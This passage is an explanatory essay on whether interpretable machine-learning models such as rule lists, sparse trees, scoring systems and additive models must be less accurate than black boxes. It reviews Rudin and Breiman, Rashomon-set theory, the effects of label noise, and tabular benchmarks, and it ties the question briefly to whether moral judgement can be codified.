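# Do interpretable models lose accuracy to black boxes, and which case does moral judgement resemble?

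## What counts as an interpretable model, and what Rudin claimed

A predictive model is a formula that uses facts about a case to guess something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay. In machine learning, a computer fits such formulas to past cases. Researchers call a model interpretable when its formula is short enough for a person to read and work through by hand. Black boxes contain so many interacting numbers that nobody can follow how an input leads to an output. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate.

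The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sketches a loan rule with three clauses. The lender refuses an applicant who has a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or who has at least four bad past accounts, or who has a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts. A refused applicant can find the clause that led to the refusal and dispute the facts behind it. A large neural network, given the same file, multiplies every entry by fitted weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a non-linear function and repeats this through many layers. Although each step is simple arithmetic, the network has no such clause for the applicant to find. The lender has to choose between accuracy and reasons only if the network predicts defaults better than the rule does.

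Rudin also calls a formula a "black box" if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict reoffending, seems to be a black box of this kind. The argument about accuracy concerns complicated formulas, since secrecy alone doesn't make a formula predict better.

### Four readable forms

Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition of interpretability, because what a radiologist can follow differs from what a judge can follow. In practice an interpretable model is one whose form someone has restricted so that people can understand it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem:

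$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the family of models considered, the $z_i$ are the $n$ past cases, the loss measures how badly the model $f$ does on each case, and the penalty grows as the model gets harder to read. The constant $C$ weights the penalty against the loss. If the loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong and the penalty is its number of rules, then $C=0.01$ means that an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point for the rule to be worth adding.

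A rule list is an ordered chain of the form "if $c_1(x)$ then predict $y_1$, else if $c_2(x)$ then predict $y_2$", and so on down to a final "else". The loan rule becomes a rule list when "refuse" follows each clause and "grant" follows the final "else".

A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. If the tree has $L$ end points, or leaves, then

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l\,\mathbf 1[x\in R_l]$$

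where $R_l$ is the set of cases that arrive at leaf $l$ and $v_l$ is the prediction there. The tree is sparse when $L$ is small.

A scoring system adds up points to get a total, $s(x)=b_0+\sum_j b_j x_j$, where the $b_j$ are whole numbers (between −10 and 10 in Rudin's version) and most are zero. The function $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$ turns the total into a probability. Doctors have devised hundreds of scoring systems because they can do the sum at a bedside.

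An additive model replaces each feature's points with a curve:

$$g(\mathbb E[y\mid x])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The function $g$ puts the outcome on a convenient scale, each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can plot and inspect, and the optional last sum covers a few pairs of features that act together. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the main modern example. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate. A curve can also follow the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can't express a pattern that depends on four or five features at once, but a tree or a neural network can.

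Rudin and colleagues concede in their 2021 survey that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. They deny only that it trades off against interpretability in general. The size of any gap therefore depends on how much a person is expected to read. A model limited to three rules will often be less accurate than one that fills a page. The claim of "no trade-off" is also much easier to defend if the definition of interpretability is broad enough to include some neural networks.

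### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of cases a model predicts correctly. It has to be measured on cases the model was not fitted to, because a flexible model can memorise the ones it was fitted to. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If 10 borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 90% accurate but useless to the lender.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. Most models produce a score, and somebody has to pick a cut-off above which to refuse the loan. Lowering the cut-off catches more defaulters and also turns away more people who would have paid. The curve plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of good payers turned away, across every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than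 a randomly chosen good payer, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\sum_{j\in -}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

The sums run over the $n_+$ defaulters and the $n_-$ good payers. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can also overstate how well a model performs. Rudin and colleagues cite a case from fertility medicine in which a sample full of obvious cases inflated the AUC.

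The accuracy gap for a task is the difference, on one of these measures, between the best black box and the best interpretable model found so far. The gap will look too wide if the interpretable model was poorly fitted, and too narrow if the black box was poorly tuned.

### The claim and its qualifications

In the best-known line of her 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin calls it a myth that "there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The word "necessarily" means she is denying only that the trade-off always exists. A single task on which an interpretable model matches every black box is enough to establish her claim, even if interpretable models lose on a hundred others.

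Rudin's disputed claim is that when data are structured, with naturally meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones after preprocessing. The complex classifiers are deep neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (the last two combine the outputs of many trees). The simple ones include decision lists and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The claim does not cover pictures, sound or running text. Preprocessing can include cleaning and recoding data and building new columns. For instance, cutting age into bands lets logistic regression follow a curve it would otherwise miss.

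Rudin also argues that interpretability raises accuracy when analysts repeatedly refit a model. They look at the result, repair mistakes in the data and fit again, and a readable model helps them find the mistakes. This is plausible but hard to check, because nearly all published comparisons fix the dataset in advance. Even if she is right, analysts could use a readable model to repair the data and then fit a black box to the repaired version.

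The 2019 paper bases its general claim on experience and earlier literature rather than a new benchmark. Rudin writes that, after work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her experience is wide, but she specialises in building interpretable models. She attributes the less favourable published record to reviewers, who tend to reject papers that show little or no gain, so researchers leave out strong simple baselines or tune them carelessly. People who publish new interpretable methods face the same temptation with black-box baselines.

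Her claim about computer vision is weaker. She grants that deep learning brought major gains there and says only that some forms of interpretability can be built into a network without loss of accuracy. Her example is a network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph, such as a head or a throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones her colleagues derived them from. A person can follow the addition, but not how the network's earlier layers lead it to score two throats as alike.

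Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, later drew the boundary differently. She divides problems into noisy ones, where the same input can go with different outcomes, and non-noisy ones, where the input determines the answer. For example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She puts vision and language in the non-noisy class and accepts that enormously complex networks dominate both. Her claim that the trade-off vanishes now applies to noisy outcomes, and her argument relies on the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that do nearly as well as the best one.

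### The DARPA chart

Rudin's main example of the myth is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA invited bids for a programme on explainable AI in August 2016 and launched it in May 2017. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. At a briefing for bidders the day after the call was issued, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed this as a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis, explainability on the other, and the names of familiar techniques placed between them.

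She objects that no data produced the chart and that neither axis has units. She doubts that any fair experiment could produce it, since the experiment would have to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference in accuracy to interpretability. Deleting parts of a complex model can also create a trade-off, but an analyst would not build a simple model for a real problem that way.

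Gunning's slide labels the graph "notional", so DARPA was not presenting it as a measurement. Gunning and Aha again called it notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), and softened the claim to "there seems to be" a tension. But the call for proposals had stated the tension as fact, without citing a comparison. It also described interpretable models as worth funding even if their performance was "less than optimal", so the programme assumed a loss of accuracy from the start.

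### Breiman's opposite claim

The assumption has a respectable source in Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped create the 1984 tree algorithm CART and later developed random forests. He had consulted on prediction problems for years before he wrote on the subject. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) states that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict, which he calls the Occam dilemma. He gives single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gives forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

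He gave numbers, which DARPA's chart did not. He compared a single CART tree with a forest on ten datasets, and the forest had a lower test error on all of them. It cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. However, he tested only one kind of tree, which is far from the best readable model anyone could find.

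Another of his examples is more awkward for him than he seems to have noticed. On records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. Breiman then ran the forest on a single variable and got 14.3%. A forest with one input is just a curve, which anybody could plot on a sheet of paper, and it beat the regression that used all nineteen. The gap that remains is two percentage points, about three patients in 155. (He had picked the variable using the same patients, so 14.3% is probably a little generous.)

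Rudin replied in 2025 that Breiman's idea of "simple" covered only linear models and CART trees. CART chooses its splits one by one and never searches for the best tree overall, so its B reflects the algorithm rather than trees in general. Modern solvers can find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* also discusses an exchange printed with the original article. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair Isaac, told Breiman that his additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman answered that the Fair Isaac method was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. One company's scorecard is not enough evidence to show which of them is right.

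Breiman did not think the dilemma should worry people much. He thought the goal of a model was to give accurate information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and that one could fit the most accurate predictor first and examine it afterwards.

### Three different questions

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A proof could settle whether interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, and so could one good counterexample, such as Hoadley's scorecard. Breiman wrote that accuracy "generally" requires complexity, which is consistent with Rudin's claim that there isn't "necessarily" a trade-off.

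They do disagree about whether a gap usually exists, and answering that requires a count over many tasks. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious. It also mentions the view that the trade-off seldom shows up in practice largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. If that is the reason, the scarcity of observed cases is only weak evidence against the trade-off.

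Whether an accuracy gap matters depends on what the model is used for. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, advise starting with simple models and moving to a complex one only if the gain is "both significant and relevant". They cite work by David Hand in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of highly complex ones. This implies that a gap is common but leaves open whether it matters. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a recent case in which the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model had 0.900. This means the black box would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. The paper treats this as a meaningful loss and favours keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards,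 the practice Rudin opposes in her title.

### Where the features come from

Any prediction has two parts. The feature stage $h$ turns raw input into meaningful quantities, and the decision rule $g$ combines those quantities into a verdict, so $f(x)=g(h(x))$. In structured data, people have already done the feature stage. For example, a credit file has a column for "recent missed payment" because people defined and recorded it. A pixel or a single word means little alone, so a model of images or text has to construct its own features, which is where neural networks have their advantage.

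An early project of Breiman's shows how much the feature stage can contribute. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a list of fragment weights whose length varies from one compound to the next. Standard methods handled the varying length badly. Breiman's team studied how chlorine appears in a spectrum and used that knowledge to write 1,500 yes–no questions that could be applied to any spectrum. A decision tree built on those questions was 95% accurate. The tree was readable, but it relied on the chemical knowledge already in the questions. Rudin's claim about structured data concerns $g$ and assumes a good $h$. Her bird network has a simple $g$ on top of an opaque $h$.

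Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, hold that nobody could write good moral judgement down as a set of rules. Rule lists and scoring systems are literal attempts to do so, so the accuracy gap looks like a limited test of that claim: collect people's verdicts on many cases, fit the best readable model and the best black box, and compare their accuracy. But predicting what people judge is different from judging well, and researchers can't tell a rule they failed to find from one that doesn't exist. A rule that mentions "cruelty" may also leave all the difficult judgement to the step that decides whether a case involves cruelty. Rudin's two boundaries also have conflicting implications for moral cases. People disagree about these cases, which makes the outcomes noisy and ought to favour simple models, but the cases mostly reach us as stories in words, and complex networks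 have been more accurate on raw text.

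## Theory: when an equally accurate simple model exists

Rudin's claim that the trade-off vanishes for noisy outcomes relies on mathematics that starts from a fact nobody disputes. Suppose one analyst may choose any model from a large class $\mathcal H$, and another may choose only from the readable models $\mathcal H_I$ inside that class. Every model open to the second analyst is also open to the first. If $R(h)$ is the share of all future cases that the model $h$ gets wrong, then

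$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H_I}R(h)$$

With unlimited data, both analysts could find the best model in their class, and the accuracy gap would be zero or positive, provided the larger class includes the readable one. A small neural network can't reproduce every decision tree, so a tree could beat it even with unlimited data.

### Why the smaller class can win

In practice data are limited, and this can favour the second analyst. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out the consequences of insisting on a readable model. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort models into readable and unreadable without looking at the training data, so that insisting on readability means learning from a smaller class. The error of the model $\hat h$ that an analyst ends up with then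 has two parts:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse model because it fits chance patterns in the training sample. Restricting the class can't reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error. The standard bound on estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases and $C$ is the capacity of the class. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way.

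Suppose the best readable model is wrong on 20% of cases and the best model in the large class on 15%. Let their capacities be 4 and 100, and take the estimation error to be exactly $\sqrt{C/m}$. With 10,000 training cases, the readable model has an error of 20% + 2% = 22% and the black box 15% + 10% = 25%. With a million cases, the errors are 20.2% and 16%. They are equal at 25,600 cases. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur, so a study that finds a loss doesn't contradict one that finds a gain. The bound describes the worst case, though, and flexible models often do much better, so nobody can use it to calculate the crossover point for a real dataset.

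Black boxes have the advantage on tasks with little noise. When the best model in a class makes almost no errors, estimation error can shrink in proportion to $C/m$ rather than $\sqrt{C/m}$. If the large class in the example contained a nearly perfect model, its estimation error with 10,000 cases would be about 1%, while the readable class would stay at 2%. The black box would then have less of both parts of the error, despite having 25 times the capacity. This fits Rudin's concession that complex networks dominate in vision, where the photograph determines the answer.

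Sometimes an accurate readable model exists but a computer can't find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from a textbook, in which a rule has three clauses joined by "or", and each clause is a set of yes–no conditions joined by "and". The loan rule in the previous section has this form. Even if such a rule fits the training data perfectly, no algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

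The problem becomes easy if the computer is allowed to write the rule in another form. The loan rule is equivalent to four conditions joined by "and", each with three alternatives, such as a short credit history, at least four bad accounts, or a recent missed payment. The computer lists every possible triple of alternatives and deletes those that some refused applicant in the data fails to meet. With 20 yes–no features, it has $40^3=64{,}000$ triples to check, which takes little time. But the resulting rule may contain thousands of triples, too many for anyone to read. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and solvers for sparse trees work well on many datasets of ordinary size.

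### The Rashomon set

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Breiman had noticed that this set is often large. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a quantity. For a class $\mathcal F$, let $\hat L(f)$ be the training error of model $f$ and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest training error. The Rashomon set contains every model within a tolerance $\theta$ of the best:

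$$\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\},\qquad \hat R_{ratio}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\frac{\text{volume of }\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta)}{\text{volume of }\mathcal F}$$

If the best model is wrong on 20% of training cases and $\theta$ is 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the chance that a model picked at random from the class belongs to this set.

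The argument compares a complex class $\mathcal F_2$ with a simple class $\mathcal F_1$ inside it. Semenova and colleagues first assume that at least one simple model comes within $\gamma$ of the best complex model on all future cases. Let $E_2$ be the best complex model's true error, $\hat E_1$ the lowest training error among the simple models, $k$ the number of simple models and $n$ the number of training cases. If both classes are finite, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

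$$-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\varepsilon)}{2n}}\ \le\ \hat E_1-E_2\ \le\ \gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 cases, 10,000 simple models and 95% confidence, the simple model's training error is at most 2.5 points below the complex model's true error and at most $\gamma$ plus 1.2 points above it. An analyst who searched only simple models would lose little accuracy. But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is the point in dispute.

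To show that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one, the paper treats the simple models $\mathcal F_1$ as a random draw from the complex models $\mathcal F_2$. If one complex model in 100 is good, a random draw of 526 models has about a 0.5% chance of missing all the good ones. In general, the draw includes a good model with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the Rashomon ratio is at least $1-\varepsilon^{1/|\mathcal F_1|}$. The paper acknowledges that this is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. The random draw represents the idea that simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones.

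The ratios they measured are tiny. They took 38 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with a tolerance of five points. The ratios they call large were around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ per cent, and the small ones were $10^{-40}$ per cent or less. At $10^{-37}$ per cent, the simple class would need more than $10^{39}$ members for a random draw to be 99% sure of including a good one. (The paper also prints a table of required ratios that are about 100,000 times lower than its own formula gives.)

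A more realistic theorem replaces the random draw with assumptions about the distance between models, measured by how much their outputs differ. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$, and that the loss is smooth, so that moving a distance $\delta$ changes it by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. If the Rashomon set has room for $B$ separate balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains a simple model, so at least $B$ simple models are accurate.

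The assumptions alone bound the gap in loss, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. The best complex model is itself a good model, so it has a simple neighbour within $\delta$, and smoothness limits that neighbour's extra loss to $K\delta$. The size of the set matters when simple models are so sparse that $K\delta$ is too large to be useful. The loss may still be flat over a wide region, and a wide enough region will contain a simple model.

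How closely a simple model can match a complex one depends on the number of features. With one feature, a staircase of $N$ steps can come within $1/(2N)$ of any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling, so ten steps can get within 0.05. A curve that goes up and down many times needs more steps. With $d$ features and a fixed grid of $N$ cells, the guaranteed error for smooth functions falls only as $N^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes twice as many cells with one feature and about a million times as many with 20. A tree can approximate almost any function, but it may have to be too large to read.

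The Rashomon ratio also depends on how the analyst writes the models down. In a linear model with one feature, the coefficients within the tolerance form an interval, which narrows as the feature's values get larger. Recording age in months rather than years makes the interval 12 times narrower, although the models make the same predictions. If the coefficient may lie between −10 and 10 in both versions, the ratio falls by a factor of 12.

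Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest counting distinct patterns of predictions on the data instead of models. This removes the problem with units, but as the class becomes flexible enough to produce every pattern, the ratio approaches a number that depends only on $\theta$ and the number of cases. For 100 cases and $\theta=0.05$, it is about $6\times10^{-23}$ whatever the data.

The paper's experiments support a weaker claim. Wherever the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, had accuracies within about five points of one another. But the algorithms also agreed on some datasets where the ratio was small. The paper recommends running several algorithms and treating agreement as a sign that a readable model is worth searching for. This is sensible, although if logistic regression is among those that agree, the analyst has probably found a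 readable model already. Five points is also a wide band compared with the gaps people usually argue about.

### Noise as a cause of large Rashomon sets

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why so many models do equally well on data about people. Their explanation begins with random noise in the labels, the recorded answers that a model learns from. If a model has error rate $L$, its loss on a case is 1 with probability $L$ and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its loss is $L(1-L)$. Noise pushes $L$ towards one half, where the variance is greatest. For instance, when a model's error rises from 5% to 32%, the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.218.

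Higher variance makes training error a poorer guide to error on new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices this and moves to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger fraction of models in the simpler class are good, because the number of bad trees grows faster with depth than the number of good ones. The analyst may then find an even simpler model among the good ones.

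The authors tested the steps separately. When they added noise to four datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) chose shallower trees. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features. They also proved that the ratio falls with depth, but only if correctly classified cases clearly outnumber misclassified ones in every leaf of every good tree.

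Much of this repeats the estimation argument. Noise makes the larger class harder to learn from, so the smaller class performs better, and the ratio rises because the analyst has switched to it. Another experiment therefore held the class fixed. Flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets increased, on average, the number of sparse trees of depth four in the Rashomon set.

They concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets relies mostly on experiments rather than tight bounds. One of the 2019 results shows that the link isn't universal. In ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), the volume of the Rashomon set doesn't depend on the outcomes, so noise in the outcomes can't enlarge it. The 2023 theorem about ridge regression concerns noise in the features.

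Rudin's argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* rests on two conditions. The data must be noisy enough to produce many good models, and the simple class must be able to represent the complex one well. If both hold, she concludes, a large Rashomon set can't occur together with a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Analysts can often estimate how noisy their data are, but it is hard to check whether models small enough to read can represent the complex class well.

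### What noise does to a measured gap

Some simple arithmetic shows how noise makes models look alike. Suppose a true rule fixes the right answer to every yes–no case, and chance flips each recorded answer with probability $r$. A model departs from the true rule on a share $d$ of cases. Where the model follows the rule, it counts as wrong whenever the answer has flipped. Where it departs from the rule, it counts as wrong whenever the answer has not flipped. Its observed error is therefore

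$$(1-d)\,r+d\,(1-r)=r+d(1-2r)$$

With $r=0.3$ and $d=0.05$, the model gives the wrong answer in one case out of 20, but its observed error is 32%, only two points above the true rule's 30%. With $r=0.45$ the gap would be half a point. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy. If those were flips of this kind, the same model would lose 4.2 points at 8.0% noise and about 1.2 points at 38.5%.

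The formula also shows that one way noise enlarges the Rashomon set is by letting in worse models. If the true rule is the best model available, a model is in the set when $d(1-2r)\le\theta$. With a tolerance of five points and no noise, a model in the set can differ from the true rule on up to 5% of cases. With $r=0.3$, it can differ on up to 12.5%, and two such models can disagree with each other on up to a quarter of all cases.

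Small gaps are also harder to detect. Suppose an analyst tests the model and the true rule on the same cases and wants the difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error. For $d=0.05$, this takes about 76 test cases without noise and about 500 with $r=0.3$. On a small test set, the analyst can easily miss a real difference.

Whether the hidden difference matters depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes from chance events, such as a borrower losing a job, a lender loses only two points of accuracy by using the simpler model. If it comes from clerical errors in the records, the simpler model gives 5% of people the wrong answer, and the measured gap understates the harm. The same question arises for records of moral choices, since people disagree about those choices.

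The formula assumes that every case is equally noisy. If the flip rate varies, departures from the rule don't lower accuracy in cases with a flip rate of 50%, but they lower it by the full amount in clear cases. A model that departs from the rule only in clear cases loses all five points, even if the average flip rate is 30%.

### Functions with no short form

For some functions, no small model of a given form works. Parity is the standard example. Take ten yes–no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and let the answer be yes when an odd number of the features are yes. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so someone who knows nine of the features can only guess. A tree that stops after nine questions is right half the time, and an exact tree needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves. An additive model fitted in the usual way consists of flat curves, because no single feature or pair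 of features shifts the odds. A neural network can represent parity exactly, which gives a gap of 50 points. (Networks often fail to learn parity over many features, so an analyst who trained one might not see that gap.)

But a person can follow parity easily by counting the yes answers and checking whether the total is odd. Parity has no short tree only because each split tests a single feature. If someone adds a column that records whether the total is odd, one split is enough. What a small tree can express therefore depends on which features are built in the feature stage.

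Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, made this dependence precise. They fix a yes–no function and a set of simple questions, and consider decision trees that use only those questions. The function is approximable if, for any distribution of cases and any required accuracy short of perfect, some finite tree matches it that accurately. It is interpretable, in their sense, if the depth of the tree also has a limit that depends on the required accuracy but not on the distribution.

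Their main example is a disc on a flat surface, where the answer is yes inside the disc and no outside. If the tree can split the surface only with vertical lines, no tree works, because a point inside the disc may lie directly below a point outside it. If it can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disc arbitrarily closely. But the tree needs more cuts as more of the cases lie near the rim, and no single depth is enough for every distribution of cases.

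A small model can separate the two groups perfectly if no cases fall in a thin ring just outside the disc, because a polygon with few sides can then be drawn around the disc within the ring. Eight cuts are enough if the ring's width is 10% of the disc's radius, and 23 are enough if it is 1%.

In another example, a decision tree must tell whether a whole number is greater than zero, but it can only ask "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on. Suppose half the cases are zero and the rest are spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to 1,000. A tree that asks ten questions can pick out only ten of the thousand positive numbers, so its error is 49.5%. The single question "is it greater than zero?" would classify every case correctly.

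Bressan and colleagues prove that if the set of questions has a finite VC dimension, every function falls into one of three cases. Either trees can't approximate it, or they can but there is no limit on the depth needed, or trees within one fixed depth can approximate it on every distribution and to every level of accuracy. The proof resembles boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. Suppose trees of some depth $d$ can do slightly better than a coin toss on every distribution of cases. Then for any finite collection of cases, some mixture of those trees gives every case a majority of correct votes. A limited number of trees sampled from the mixture still gives the right majority. Attaching the sampled trees end to end makes one deeper tree that counts their votes.

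A tree of constant depth can still be too deep to read. A companion theorem limits the depth to $\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $d$ is the depth at which trees always beat a coin toss by a margin of $\gamma$. If trees of depth three always beat a coin toss by ten percentage points, the theorem guarantees an error of 5% only at a depth of more than 300 questions. A much shallower tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

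### From theorems to a real dataset

The theorems answer general questions but are harder to apply to one dataset, because their conditions concern all future cases and an analyst sees only a sample. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that nobody can check whether the true Rashomon set contains a simple model. Bressan and colleagues require a tree to work for every possible distribution, but a real dataset comes from only one, so a function that fails their test may still have a short, accurate tree for the cases that occur.

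An analyst can learn more by fitting models. If a readable model has a 21% error on held-out cases and the best black box has 20%, the gap is about one percentage point, give or take sampling error, and no theorem is needed to show it. Benchmarks can show how often a readable model comes this close. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence that none exists, because the algorithm may have missed a good one or the analyst may have chosen the wrong form.

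For small model classes, a computer can remove some of that doubt. Semenova and colleagues used TreeFARMS, a program that lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set. A complete search like this can show that no tree up to a certain size, using the given columns, reaches a certain accuracy on the training data. It can't exclude a short rule based on an unrecorded column.

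## Benchmarks on structured data

Researchers measure how often a readable model comes close to the best black box by running the same models on many tables and comparing the scores. They have done this for more than thirty years, and the answer has changed as new models have appeared.

### From one-column rules to additive models

Robert Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that predict an outcome from a single column of data. His program divided each column's values into ranges, predicted the most common outcome in each range, and kept the column whose rule made the fewest errors. On most of 16 popular datasets, this rule was only a few percentage points less accurate than a decision tree from a leading algorithm of the time. Either simple rules were better than people had thought, or the datasets researchers relied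 on were easy.

David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that each refinement of a simple model adds less accuracy than the one before. These small gains are measured on test cases drawn from the same source as the training cases. A bank's applicants next year will differ from this year's, and that difference can easily affect accuracy more than the refinement does.

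In medicine, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, where the study design was weaker, machine learning was ahead by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. But the typical study had only about 1,250 patients, so estimation error could have cancelled an advantage that machine learning would show in larger samples. The review also counted single decision trees, which are readable, as machine learning, so it did not strictly compare readable models with black boxes.

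Logistic regression is also a weak representative of readable models, because it gives each feature only a straight-line effect on the log-odds, while the EBM can fit a curve. The EBM starts with a flat curve for every feature. In each round it takes one feature, fits a very small tree on that feature alone to the errors that remain, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. After thousands of rounds each feature has a detailed curve, and the program may then add a few pair terms. Boosted-tree programs such as LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost also add up many small trees fitted to the remaining errors, but their trees can use several features at once, so nobody can separate the total into one curve per feature.

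Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model's settings and cross-validated the results, which took 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. The word "strict" makes this a weak claim, as "necessarily" does in Rudin's. Some of the authors had developed IGANN, one of the newer additive models. However, they tuned both groups of models seriously, and Rudin had complained that reviewers seldom demand this for simple baselines.

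### Differences among readable models

The accuracy gap depends on which interpretable model the analyst tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. The study ran nine methods on 137 regression tasks, where the model predicts an amount, and seven on 79 classification tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. Four methods appear in both groups, so the paper's total of sixteen counts them twice. The study excluded synthetic datasets, many of which come from physics equations and would favour methods that can express those equations.

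They also restricted the methods to keep the results readable. For example, no decision tree could be more than six questions deep, which allows at most 64 leaves. They made up to 50 attempts to find good settings for each method on each dataset, within a time limit.

On regression tasks the methods formed a clear order, with EBM and symbolic regression first, IGANN and a polynomial model next, then decision trees, and plain linear models last. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, built from operations such as addition and multiplication, that fits the data. Using linear regression to represent interpretable models would therefore overstate their accuracy gap with black boxes on many of these tasks.

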